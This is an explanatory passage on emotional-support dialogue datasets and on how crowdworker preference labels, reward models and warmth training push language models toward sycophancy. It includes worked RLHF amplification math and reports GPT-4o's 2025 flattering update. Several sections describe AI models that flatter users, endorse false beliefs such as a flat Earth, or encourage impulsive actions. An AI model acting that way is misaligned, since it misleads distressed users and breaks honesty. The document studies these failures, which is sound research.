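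All nine systems were also less specific than the listeners, meaning they used more words that appear in many replies. All but one scored lower than the listeners on reflection, a counselling skill that involves showing someone you have understood what they said. But the listeners scored poorly too, and Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues suggest that developers who want better reflections may need to do something other than imitate people. They calculated the reflection scores with a model developed for training counsellors, which may score casual chat inaccurately, so this result is less certain than the finding about repetition.

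### AI models write the next datasets

Researchers who wanted more conversations than workers could provide began to generate them from the workers' examples. According to Lee and colleagues' review, AugESC fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter language model on 100 samples from ESConv, then had it continue conversations from EmpatheticDialogues to produce 65,000 support sessions. ExTES started with ESConv and used ChatGPT to generate about 11,000 dialogues in 36 kinds of situation, doubling the number of strategies to 16. Human judges rated the quality of ExTES as comparable to ESConv's, which is reassuring only to the extent that ESConv is a good standard.

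A third collection, ServeForEmo, divides the work between three roles, all played by language models. One describes a problem, another chooses a support strategy, and the third writes the reply. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* combines its 3,743 dialogues with the 1,300 in ESConv to train a model that runs on a phone. Crowdworkers wrote only about 39% of the messages in the combined data, but the AI-written dialogues follow a similar scheme of strategies, including self-disclosure. The AI-written self-disclosures are false before any model trains on them, whereas a crowdworker's could have described a real experience.

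The crowdworkers who acted as supporters in ESConv tagged each message with one strategy, and *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) notes that nearly all later studies still give each turn a single strategy. The paper also describes ESConv as a widely used benchmark.

### Which strategies large models favour

Large language models can also play the supporter without being fine-tuned on the workers' conversations, but they then use different strategies from the workers. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues as evidence that such models systematically prefer some strategies. In *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) also describe a "considerable preference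 bias" and low accuracy in planning strategies. Accuracy on ESConv usually means choosing the same tag as the worker, so a model can lose points for a sensible choice that the worker didn't make.

*Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, from November 2026, gives figures for conversations in which AI models wrote the supporter's messages. It compares ten datasets, seven of them fully synthetic, and uses one language model to label the strategies in all of them. The table includes ESConv and four of the synthetic datasets:

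| Dataset | Questions | Affirmation | Suggestions | Self-disclosure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ESConv (crowdworkers) | 23.8% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| PsychEval (GPT-5, from clinical cases) | 47.4% | 2.0% | 46.6% | 0.1% |
| SimPsyDial (GPT-4, from online posts) | 17.6% | 17.1% | 49.0% | 0.1% |
| Zero-shot (one model writes both sides) | 14.1% | 50.1% | 17.9% | 1.8% |
| Dual Agent (separate seeker and supporter) | 4.7% | 47.5% | 38.2% | 0.0% |

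The AI supporters relied on one or two strategies, which differed between datasets. Much of this reflects their instructions. The prompt for the last two datasets emphasised validation, and half of the supporter's messages were affirmations. But telling GPT-4o to use a more balanced mix only reduced the combined share of affirmations and suggestions from 79.8% to 78.5%, compared with about 35% in ESConv.

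The simulated seekers also behaved differently. About 67% of ESConv conversations end with the seeker in a positive state, compared with 84% in SimPsyDial and 88% in another dataset, PsyChain. Dual Agent had the opposite problem, with 44% of seekers never changing between positive and negative, compared with fewer than 1% in ESConv.

A subtler difference is how much the seeker's next message depends on what the supporter has just done. The researchers measured this with conditional mutual information, written

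$$I(X_t;Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t)$$

Here *X*ₜ is the supporter's strategy, *Y*ₜ is the seeker's current level of distress (low, medium or high) and *Y*ₜ₊₁ is the next level. The result measures, in bits, how much the strategy helps to predict the next level when the current one is already known. After adjustment for the stage of the conversation, it was 0.039 in ESConv and 0.007 in conversations by GPT-4o. Explicit instructions to make the two sides respond to each other raised GPT-4o's figure to 0.013. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none closed as much as 15% of the gap.

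The paper warns that a model trained on such conversations may learn when people usually recover but not which replies help them. The concern is reasonable, but the human figure is also tiny compared with the maximum of about 1.58 bits for three levels of distress. The workers' strategies therefore predict very little about how the seeker will feel next.

The comparison also treats ESConv as the "real" conversations, but its supporters were paid workers who had taken a short tutorial. A difference from ESConv shows only that an AI supporter behaves unlike these workers, which is sometimes an improvement. For example, an AI system should disclose fewer personal experiences than the workers did, because it has none of its own.

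### Seekers who don't cooperate

Because of ESConv's filters, a model trained on it learns from few examples of people who resist help or barely answer. To test how models cope with such people, Heo, Jin and Jo (2026) built a simulated seeker in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*. They trained it on 11,066 Reddit conversations and can adjust nine of its features, including how much it resists advice, how much it discloses and how long its messages are.

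The researchers tested seven language models as supporters: GPT-5-mini, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and five versions of that Llama model, each fine-tuned on a different support dataset. Two of those datasets were ESConv and ExTES. Each supporter talked to 300 simulated seekers, and another language model graded the conversations from 1 to 5. They repeated the test with older, more cooperative simulators.

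The supporters did worse with the new seekers. To check that the grader wasn't just reacting to gloomy conversations, two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 dialogues. They scored the supporters lower with the new seekers than with one of the cooperative simulators, by 1.9 points for informativeness, 1.6 for suggestions, 1.2 for identifying the problem and 0.9 for comforting. Supporters tended to keep apologising to seekers who resisted and keep questioning those who gave short answers.

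The drop may occur because the models lack the skill to help reluctant people, or because such people are hard for anyone to help in 20 turns. Heo and colleagues didn't test human supporters, so their results can't show which explanation is right. The averages also combine all seven models, so they don't show that training on ESConv made the problem worse.

GPT-5-mini did best overall, ahead of all five versions fine-tuned on support data. In 2021, training on ESConv gave a chatbot a large advantage over the same chatbot without it, but by 2026 a stronger general model could outperform fine-tuned ones with only a prompt. GPT-5-mini may have scored higher because the grader, GPT-4o-mini, came from the same developer.

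The grading still awards points for skills from the workers' framework, including identification, comforting, suggestions and sharing experiences. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) also uses ESConv and ExTES, but adds a separate test with avoidant, passive and negative seekers.

### What is known about large assistants

None of these experiments shows that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini learned to comfort people from EmpatheticDialogues or ESConv. Both datasets are public, so developers may have included them in training, but Lee and colleagues describe the training data of large language models as opaque. Similar wording is weak evidence, because people wrote "I'm sorry to hear that" online long before either dataset existed. Liu and colleagues' small model closely reproduced the workers' mix of strategies, while the large models used far less self-disclosure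 and much more of a few other strategies. This suggests that the large models haven't simply learned the workers' habits. But the prompts also affected which strategies the large models used, so they may respond differently to an ordinary user.

The workers' influence is easier to trace when researchers openly use the datasets with a large model, as four of the ten studies of large language models in Lee and colleagues' review did. In two of those four, the researchers put examples from EmpatheticDialogues into the prompt, so the workers' replies could guide the model without changing its parameters. None of these studies measured any influence from training, which would require a developer to train the same large assistant with and without the workers' conversations and compare how the two respond to people in distress.

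## How preference labels shape reward models and assistants

Crowdworkers' choices affect an assistant less directly than the replies they write, because the choices are first used to train a reward model. A model trained to imitate people roughly reproduces the proportions in its data, but an assistant trained for reward shifts towards whatever the reward model scores higher. A mild preference among workers can therefore become a strong tendency in the assistant.

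### From a 59% preference to a 97% habit

In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis of HH-RLHF, workers preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, or 59% against 41% excluding ties.

Suppose a reward model learns only one thing from these choices, whether a reply agrees with the user. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the bonus for agreement that best fits the data is

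$$b=\ln\frac{35.5}{24.9}\approx 0.35$$

The developer then trains the assistant to earn reward, but usually adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model, since an assistant that chases reward alone may stop making sense. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where *π*₀ is the original model, *π* is the trained one, and KL measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original's. The number *β* sets the price of moving. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

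$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With a bonus of 0.35, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by about 2 when *β* is 0.5 and by about 35 when *β* is 0.1. The result also depends on how often the original model agreed:

| Agreement before training | After, *β* = 1 | After, *β* = 0.5 | After, *β* = 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 59% | 67% | 97% |
| 10% | 14% | 18% | 79% |
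| 1% | 1.4% | 2% | 26% |

An assistant that starts at 50% matches the workers' own rate when *β* is 1 and exaggerates it when *β* is lower. Moving from 50% to 97% raises the average reward by 0.17. The penalty for that move would exceed the gain at a *β* of 0.5, where it is 0.28, but not at 0.1, where it is only 0.06. In Community Alignment, where people were close to indifferent, the same calculation gives a bonus of only 0.10, which still raises a 50% rate to 73% at a *β* of 0.1.

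The example treats agreement as a yes-or-no feature, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues rated it on a seven-point scale. It gives agreement the same bonus for every message, whereas the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF mostly disappeared when users made invalid moral claims. It also assumes that agreement is unrelated to anything else the reward model scores and that training reaches the exact optimum.

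In practice, a reward model also scores accuracy, relevance and style. If agreeing replies are often wrong and wrong replies score lower, the lower score can cancel the bonus for agreeing. Developers can also stop training well before the optimum. The 97% therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for any assistant.

### When training increases agreement and when it doesn't

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result that doesn't depend on a single feature. They consider messages in which the user holds a false belief. Let *A* be 1 if a reply endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. If training reaches the optimum above, the rate of endorsement changes by

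$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

The covariance is positive when the original model's endorsing replies tend to carry more weight than its corrections, with *e*^(*r*/*β*) as the weight. (Shapira and colleagues use *β* for the inverse of the quantity here, so in their paper a larger *β* means stronger training.) Because *A* is either 0 or 1, the change can also be written as

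$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

where *p* is the original rate of endorsement, *m*₁ is the average weight of endorsing replies and *m*₀ is the average weight of corrections. In the example above, *p* is 0.5, *m*₁ is about 35 and *m*₀ is 1, which gives the rise of 47 points.

Endorsement doesn't increase if *m*₁ is no larger than *m*₀. Preference training therefore reduces sycophancy if the reward model scores corrections highly enough. But a higher average score for corrections isn't always sufficient, because the weights grow exponentially with the score and a few very high scores can dominate. Suppose every correction scores 0.3, while 95% of endorsements score 0 and the other 5%, perhaps the most charming ones, score 2. Endorsements then average only 0.1. If the starting rate of endorsement is 50%, training at a *β* of 1 lowers it slightly, to 49%, but stronger training,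 at 0.5, raises it to 67%. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only a lightly trained assistant, would miss the problem.

Shapira and colleagues add that amplification effectively disappears when the original model is confident of the facts, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then close to zero. This holds for weak training, but with strong training the difference in weights can outweigh the small starting rate. In the table, for example, the rate of a habit rises from 1% to 26%.

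When workers compare an endorsement with a correction, the average difference in reward depends on the average log-odds of choosing the endorsement, not on how often workers choose it overall. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, 58% of workers choose the endorsement, and in the tenth only 2% do, because the endorsement is dangerous. Workers choose endorsements 52% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.10, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average. A few cases in which nearly everyone rejects an endorsement can outweigh many mild preferences for it. This is also a reason to distrust the 0.35 bonus, which comes from choices pooled across very different messages.

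Shapira and colleagues suggest that the tilt should be strongest when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies, because that person is likely to believe any mistakes in the message. They call this a conjecture and don't test it. It would apply more to HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, where people judged replies to their own messages, than to InstructGPT, whose contractors mostly judged replies to customers. Separating the two roles has a drawback for emotional support, because an outside judge can't report whether a reply made the person feel heard.

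#### Testing the theory on reward models

Their experiments used factual questions combined with either a user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or a challenge to a correct answer. For each message, a language model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored all 128. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the messages.

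They then tested whether these scores predicted behaviour. A model wrote several replies to each message and a program kept the one with the highest reward, a method known as best-of-N. Choosing from more replies made the final answer more sycophantic where endorsements had scored higher, and less sycophantic where corrections had. An assistant trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than its starting model.

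This is good evidence for the mechanism, since the same selection procedure pushed behaviour in opposite directions depending on the reward. It is weaker evidence about crowdworkers, because Shapira and colleagues scored replies with finished reward models and didn't trace the scores to particular labels. They also used questions with right answers, unlike most of what people say when they are upset.

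Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing endorsement. The developer subtracts *β* ln(*m*₁/*m*₀) from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief, when that amount is positive. In the worked example it is 0.35, the same as the bonus that the workers' choices created. Endorsement is hard to detect because it can be implied, and they warn that a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. In emotional support, a detector that mistook "Anyone would be worn out" for an endorsement like "You're right to cut him off" would train the assistant to be cold.

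### Rewards that name empathy

Some researchers have rewarded empathy directly instead of relying on general helpfulness to produce it. In *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a system called EmpRL. They first fine-tuned a model with 220 million parameters on the replies that crowdworkers wrote as listeners in EmpatheticDialogues. They then trained three classifiers, one for each kind of empathy in EPITOME, on 3,084 Reddit exchanges that EPITOME's crowdworkers had graded.

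During reinforcement learning, the classifiers graded both the model's reply and the reply a real listener had written to the same message. The reward was

$$R=e^{-L}$$

where *L* is the total mismatch between the two sets of grades. A perfect match earns 1, and the reward falls towards 0 as the mismatch grows.

The model therefore earns reward for matching the listener's level of empathy. This has the advantage that the model can't raise its score by adding more and more sympathy, but it also rewards the model for copying the listeners' habits. If the classifiers find no empathy in the listener's "nice" about the enchiladas, the model earns the most reward by showing none either.

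Ma and colleagues report that the match between the model's grades and the listeners' rose from 65.7% to 69.4% (an F1 score averaged over the three kinds of empathy). The same classifiers supplied the reward and measured the result, so the increase shows that training worked but not that the replies improved. Three graduate students from the research team rated replies to 100 conversations and gave EmpRL 3.73 out of 5 for empathy, versus 3.20 for a larger fine-tuned Llama model and 4.19 for the version of ChatGPT then available. They didn't rate the same small model before reinforcement learning, so there is no evidence that people noticed the effect of the reward.

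Ma and colleagues needed to penalize the model for moving away from the original version (*β* = 0.2). Without the penalty, replies became less fluent as training continued, and the team had to stop training that version after 600 steps instead of 1,600.

#### When a judge's instructions reward agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a different kind of reward, in which a language model judges replies by written criteria. They started with 3,602 values that AI models had expressed in real conversations and searched for 20 likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Another model, Claude Opus, wrote the criteria for each value. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the criteria rewarded it. The supportiveness criteria favoured replies to users that "validate their views", and the social harmony criteria included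 an instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a judge that emphasised the value and another with a judge that emphasised its opposite. The messages came from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, but the judge's choices replaced the human ones. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of replies when the judge emphasised a value, 36.93% when it emphasised the opposite, and 37.89% when it was neutral. Compared with the neutral judge, emphasising a value raised the rate by about two percentage points, and emphasising its opposite lowered it by about one.

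The effect appeared for all 20 values and was still growing when training stopped. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the gap rose from 1.66 to 2.95 points. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. But the researchers had picked these values to expose the problem. When they chose 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions, so 2.95 points is not the usual gap when a judge is asked to reward something kind.

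The wording of the criteria seems to matter more than the value they describe. "Validate their views" treats agreement as support, whereas criteria that rewarded acknowledging a person's feelings might not. The results for empathy were mixed. The judge that emphasised the opposite of empathy still produced slightly more inappropriate agreement than the neutral judge, which happened for no other value. Discouraging empathy evidently does not reliably make a model more willing to disagree.

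### Training for warmth

Fine-tuning can also make a model more sycophantic without a reward model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five language models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, to imitate warmer replies. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and converted each chatbot reply into a version with more empathy, validating language and informality, meant to keep the same content. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), puts the training set at 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies.

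They then asked the original and warm models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made.

| What the message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and a statement of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

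In one example, a user is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The warm model's reply expresses sympathy and agrees ("You're right, the Earth is flat!"), while the original model's reply corrects the mistake.

Several checks suggest that warmth was the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which did worse on one. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the 7.4 points only to 7.0. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies, those models made about as many errors as before, or fewer. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too.

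The training replies were supposed to keep their factual content, so they shouldn't have taught the models to endorse false beliefs. One explanation is that the models had already learned from human writing that warm people tend to avoid contradiction, so training them for warmth also made them avoid it. If so, a reward model could cause the same problem even if workers had rewarded only a kind tone. This study suggests that agreement is linked to other features of a reply, although the worked example treats it as separate.

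The experiment didn't use crowdworkers' labels or reinforcement learning, and a trivia question with a sad sentence attached is very different from a conversation about someone's life. But the result fits Yang and colleagues' finding that much of the sycophancy in open models appears when they learn from demonstrations.

### Would therapists' labels give a different reward model?

If preference labels determine what a reward model scores highly, labels that follow a counselling standard should produce a different reward model from general labels. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) come closest to testing this in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*. With specialists in social work and psychiatry, they wrote seven principles for replying to a client. Four cover empathy, relevance, clarity and safety. The other three cover helping clients explore their thoughts, supporting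 their control over their own decisions, and matching the reply to their readiness to change.

Four language models wrote replies to each of 26,483 client messages, and GPT-4o, rather than therapists, scored the replies from 1 to 5 on every principle. Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores and kept pairs of replies that differed by at least one point. The resulting dataset, PsyCoPref, has about 34,000 training pairs.

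Two psychotherapists hired through Upwork checked 200 pairs. They agreed with each other on 174, and one agreed with GPT-4o's choice on 184 and the other on 170. Assuming either reply was equally likely to be the better one, the therapists' agreement with each other gives a kappa of 0.74, far higher than the figure of about 0.26 for Anthropic's researchers and workers. The comparison is unfair to the workers because Zhang and colleagues had removed pairs whose replies were close in quality.

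The therapists only checked a sample because of the cost. Each received $1,500, at about $60 an hour, for judging roughly 500 items in the whole project. At about $3 an item, having one therapist judge all the training pairs would have cost around $100,000.

Zhang and colleagues then tested several reward models on 2,324 new pairs that GPT-4o had labelled in the same way:

| Reward model | Matched the PsyCoPref label |
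|---|---:|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 57.9% |
| Skywork, 27 billion | 69.2% |
| Nemotron, 70 billion | 87.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion, trained on general preferences | 81.7% |
| The same Llama, trained on general preferences and PsyCoPref | 97.5% |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that labels matter, because both use the same underlying model. Adding PsyCoPref removed most of the errors. Accuracy on a general test of reward models also rose slightly, from 86.6% to 87.2%, so the counselling standard didn't conflict with general helpfulness. General preferences were still useful on their own, leading to the right choice in four out of five pairs.

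The reward model matched GPT-4o's labels 97.5% of the time, but the two therapists matched them only 88.5% of the time on average. The model has therefore learned GPT-4o's judgment rather than a therapist's, including the choices that therapists would dispute.

Zhang and colleagues used the new reward model to train an assistant, with *β* set to 0.1, the strongest setting in the worked example. When GPT-4o judged the assistant's replies against its own, it chose the assistant's 87% of the time, or 77% when both had to be about the same length. The therapists also preferred the assistant's replies overall.

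But in one published example, neither the winning nor the losing reply suggests a medical assessment or asks whether the client is safe. The client describes months of growing paranoia, including fears that relatives will kill them and that someone has poisoned a water fountain. The winning reply acknowledges the distress, asks about other symptoms and offers techniques for reducing anxiety. The principles tell a judge to penalise harmful language, but that doesn't necessarily reward a reply that checks for danger. Zhang and colleagues intend the replies as suggestions for therapists to review, which reduces the risk.

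#### Subtle faults in counselling replies

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 existing reward models and AI judges on cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. Its 118 cases, each with six sessions, came from textbooks, a professional association's website and a synthetic collection. In each pair of replies, the preferred one was the counsellor's original. A language model wrote the other, under instructions to include a subtle version of something clients complain about, such as a therapist judging them or leaving them with less hope.

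Three licensed practitioners each read 200 pairs of replies and chose the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. The automated systems chose it in 65% to 86% of all pairs, so the best of them did about as well as the lowest-scoring practitioner.

When the systems had to pick the original from five replies, their accuracy fell to between 40% and 73%. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that tests with pairs overstate how well reward models work. But much of the drop is expected, because a system that is right in 80% of pairs would choose the original over four other replies only 41% of the time if its errors were independent. The systems with about that accuracy in pairs scored 54% to 58%. The five-reply test is still informative, because training an assistant involves picking the best of many replies.

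The six leading systems were better at detecting misconduct by the therapist (86% of pairs) than harm from the treatment itself, such as worsening problems or lost motivation (79%). The crowdworkers and language models in the comparison with communication experts were also poor at detecting dismissive replies. A reward model that misses such faults can't train an assistant to avoid them.

Neither study had crowdworkers and therapists label the same pairs. GPT-4o produced PsyCoPref's labels, and Zhou and colleagues tested reward models that were already trained. In *PRMB*, the original replies may also differ in style from the AI-written ones, which could make the choice easier or harder for reasons unrelated to counselling. A direct test would train two copies of one reward model on identical pairs, one with the crowdworkers' choices and the other with the therapists', and compare the resulting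 assistants.

### How OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to distress

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the most detailed published account of how a reward can go wrong in a widely used assistant. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. According to the account, OpenAI trains its models on ideal replies written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with several rewards. These cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave.

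The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

An invented example shows how changing only the weights of the two rewards can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward subtracts 0.3 points for undeserved agreement and the thumbs reward adds 0.5. With weights of 1 and 0.2, the total is −0.2, and at a *β* of 0.1, the rate of undeserved agreement falls from 50% to 12%. With equal weights of 0.6, the total is +0.12 and the rate rises from 50% to 77%.

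In this case, the extra feedback came from users, not paid workers. If anything, OpenAI's account suggests that the main reward was better than users' immediate reactions, though OpenAI doesn't explain whose judgments that reward reflected. It also calls its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That is difficult because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, it is hard to know which replies contributed to a later benefit, whereas approval is available immediately and in large quantities.

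#### Clinicians and written principles

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners have since contributed to OpenAI's work on the most serious conversations, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They wrote ideal replies and rated the safety of models' answers, jobs that crowdworkers do elsewhere, and advised on the company's approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies and used them to train and test the model.

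One of its examples shows how to validate a user's feelings without endorsing their beliefs. A frightened user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear and stress but also states, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It then suggests ways to calm down and people to contact. A reward for agreement would penalize this reply, and a reward for immediate comfort might too.

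Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. Their comparison is better evidence than OpenAI's automated scores, which rose from 27% to 92% in difficult mental health conversations, because those scores measured compliance with the same guides that shaped the training. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the clinicians' own contributions helped.

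Clinicians also disagree with each other. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which would be a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54 if desirable and undesirable replies were equally common. A reward that averages their verdicts loses minority views, as does one based on crowdworkers' choices.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further changes to policies and training, again with advice from mental health experts. The model now gives more weight to warning signs that build up over a conversation. In the company's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the rate of safe replies rose by 50%. Single comparisons between two replies are a poor way to teach this, because a request that looks harmless by itself may be alarming given what the person said earlier.

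Written principles and AI judges can replace many of the choices that crowdworkers used to make. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods, since a rule doesn't inherit the raters' preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment is a reason for caution, because a judge with a badly worded rule can reward agreement too. People can at least read a rule, so a developer can find "validate their views" in a set of criteria and rewrite it. Finding the same preference in thousands of workers' choices requires statistical analysis.

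The clinicians worked mainly on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional dependence on AI. OpenAI estimated that at most 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of any one of these. Someone who has shouted at her children after three weeks of hospital visits would usually fall outside all three areas, and OpenAI doesn't explain in its statements whose judgments shape the reply she gets.
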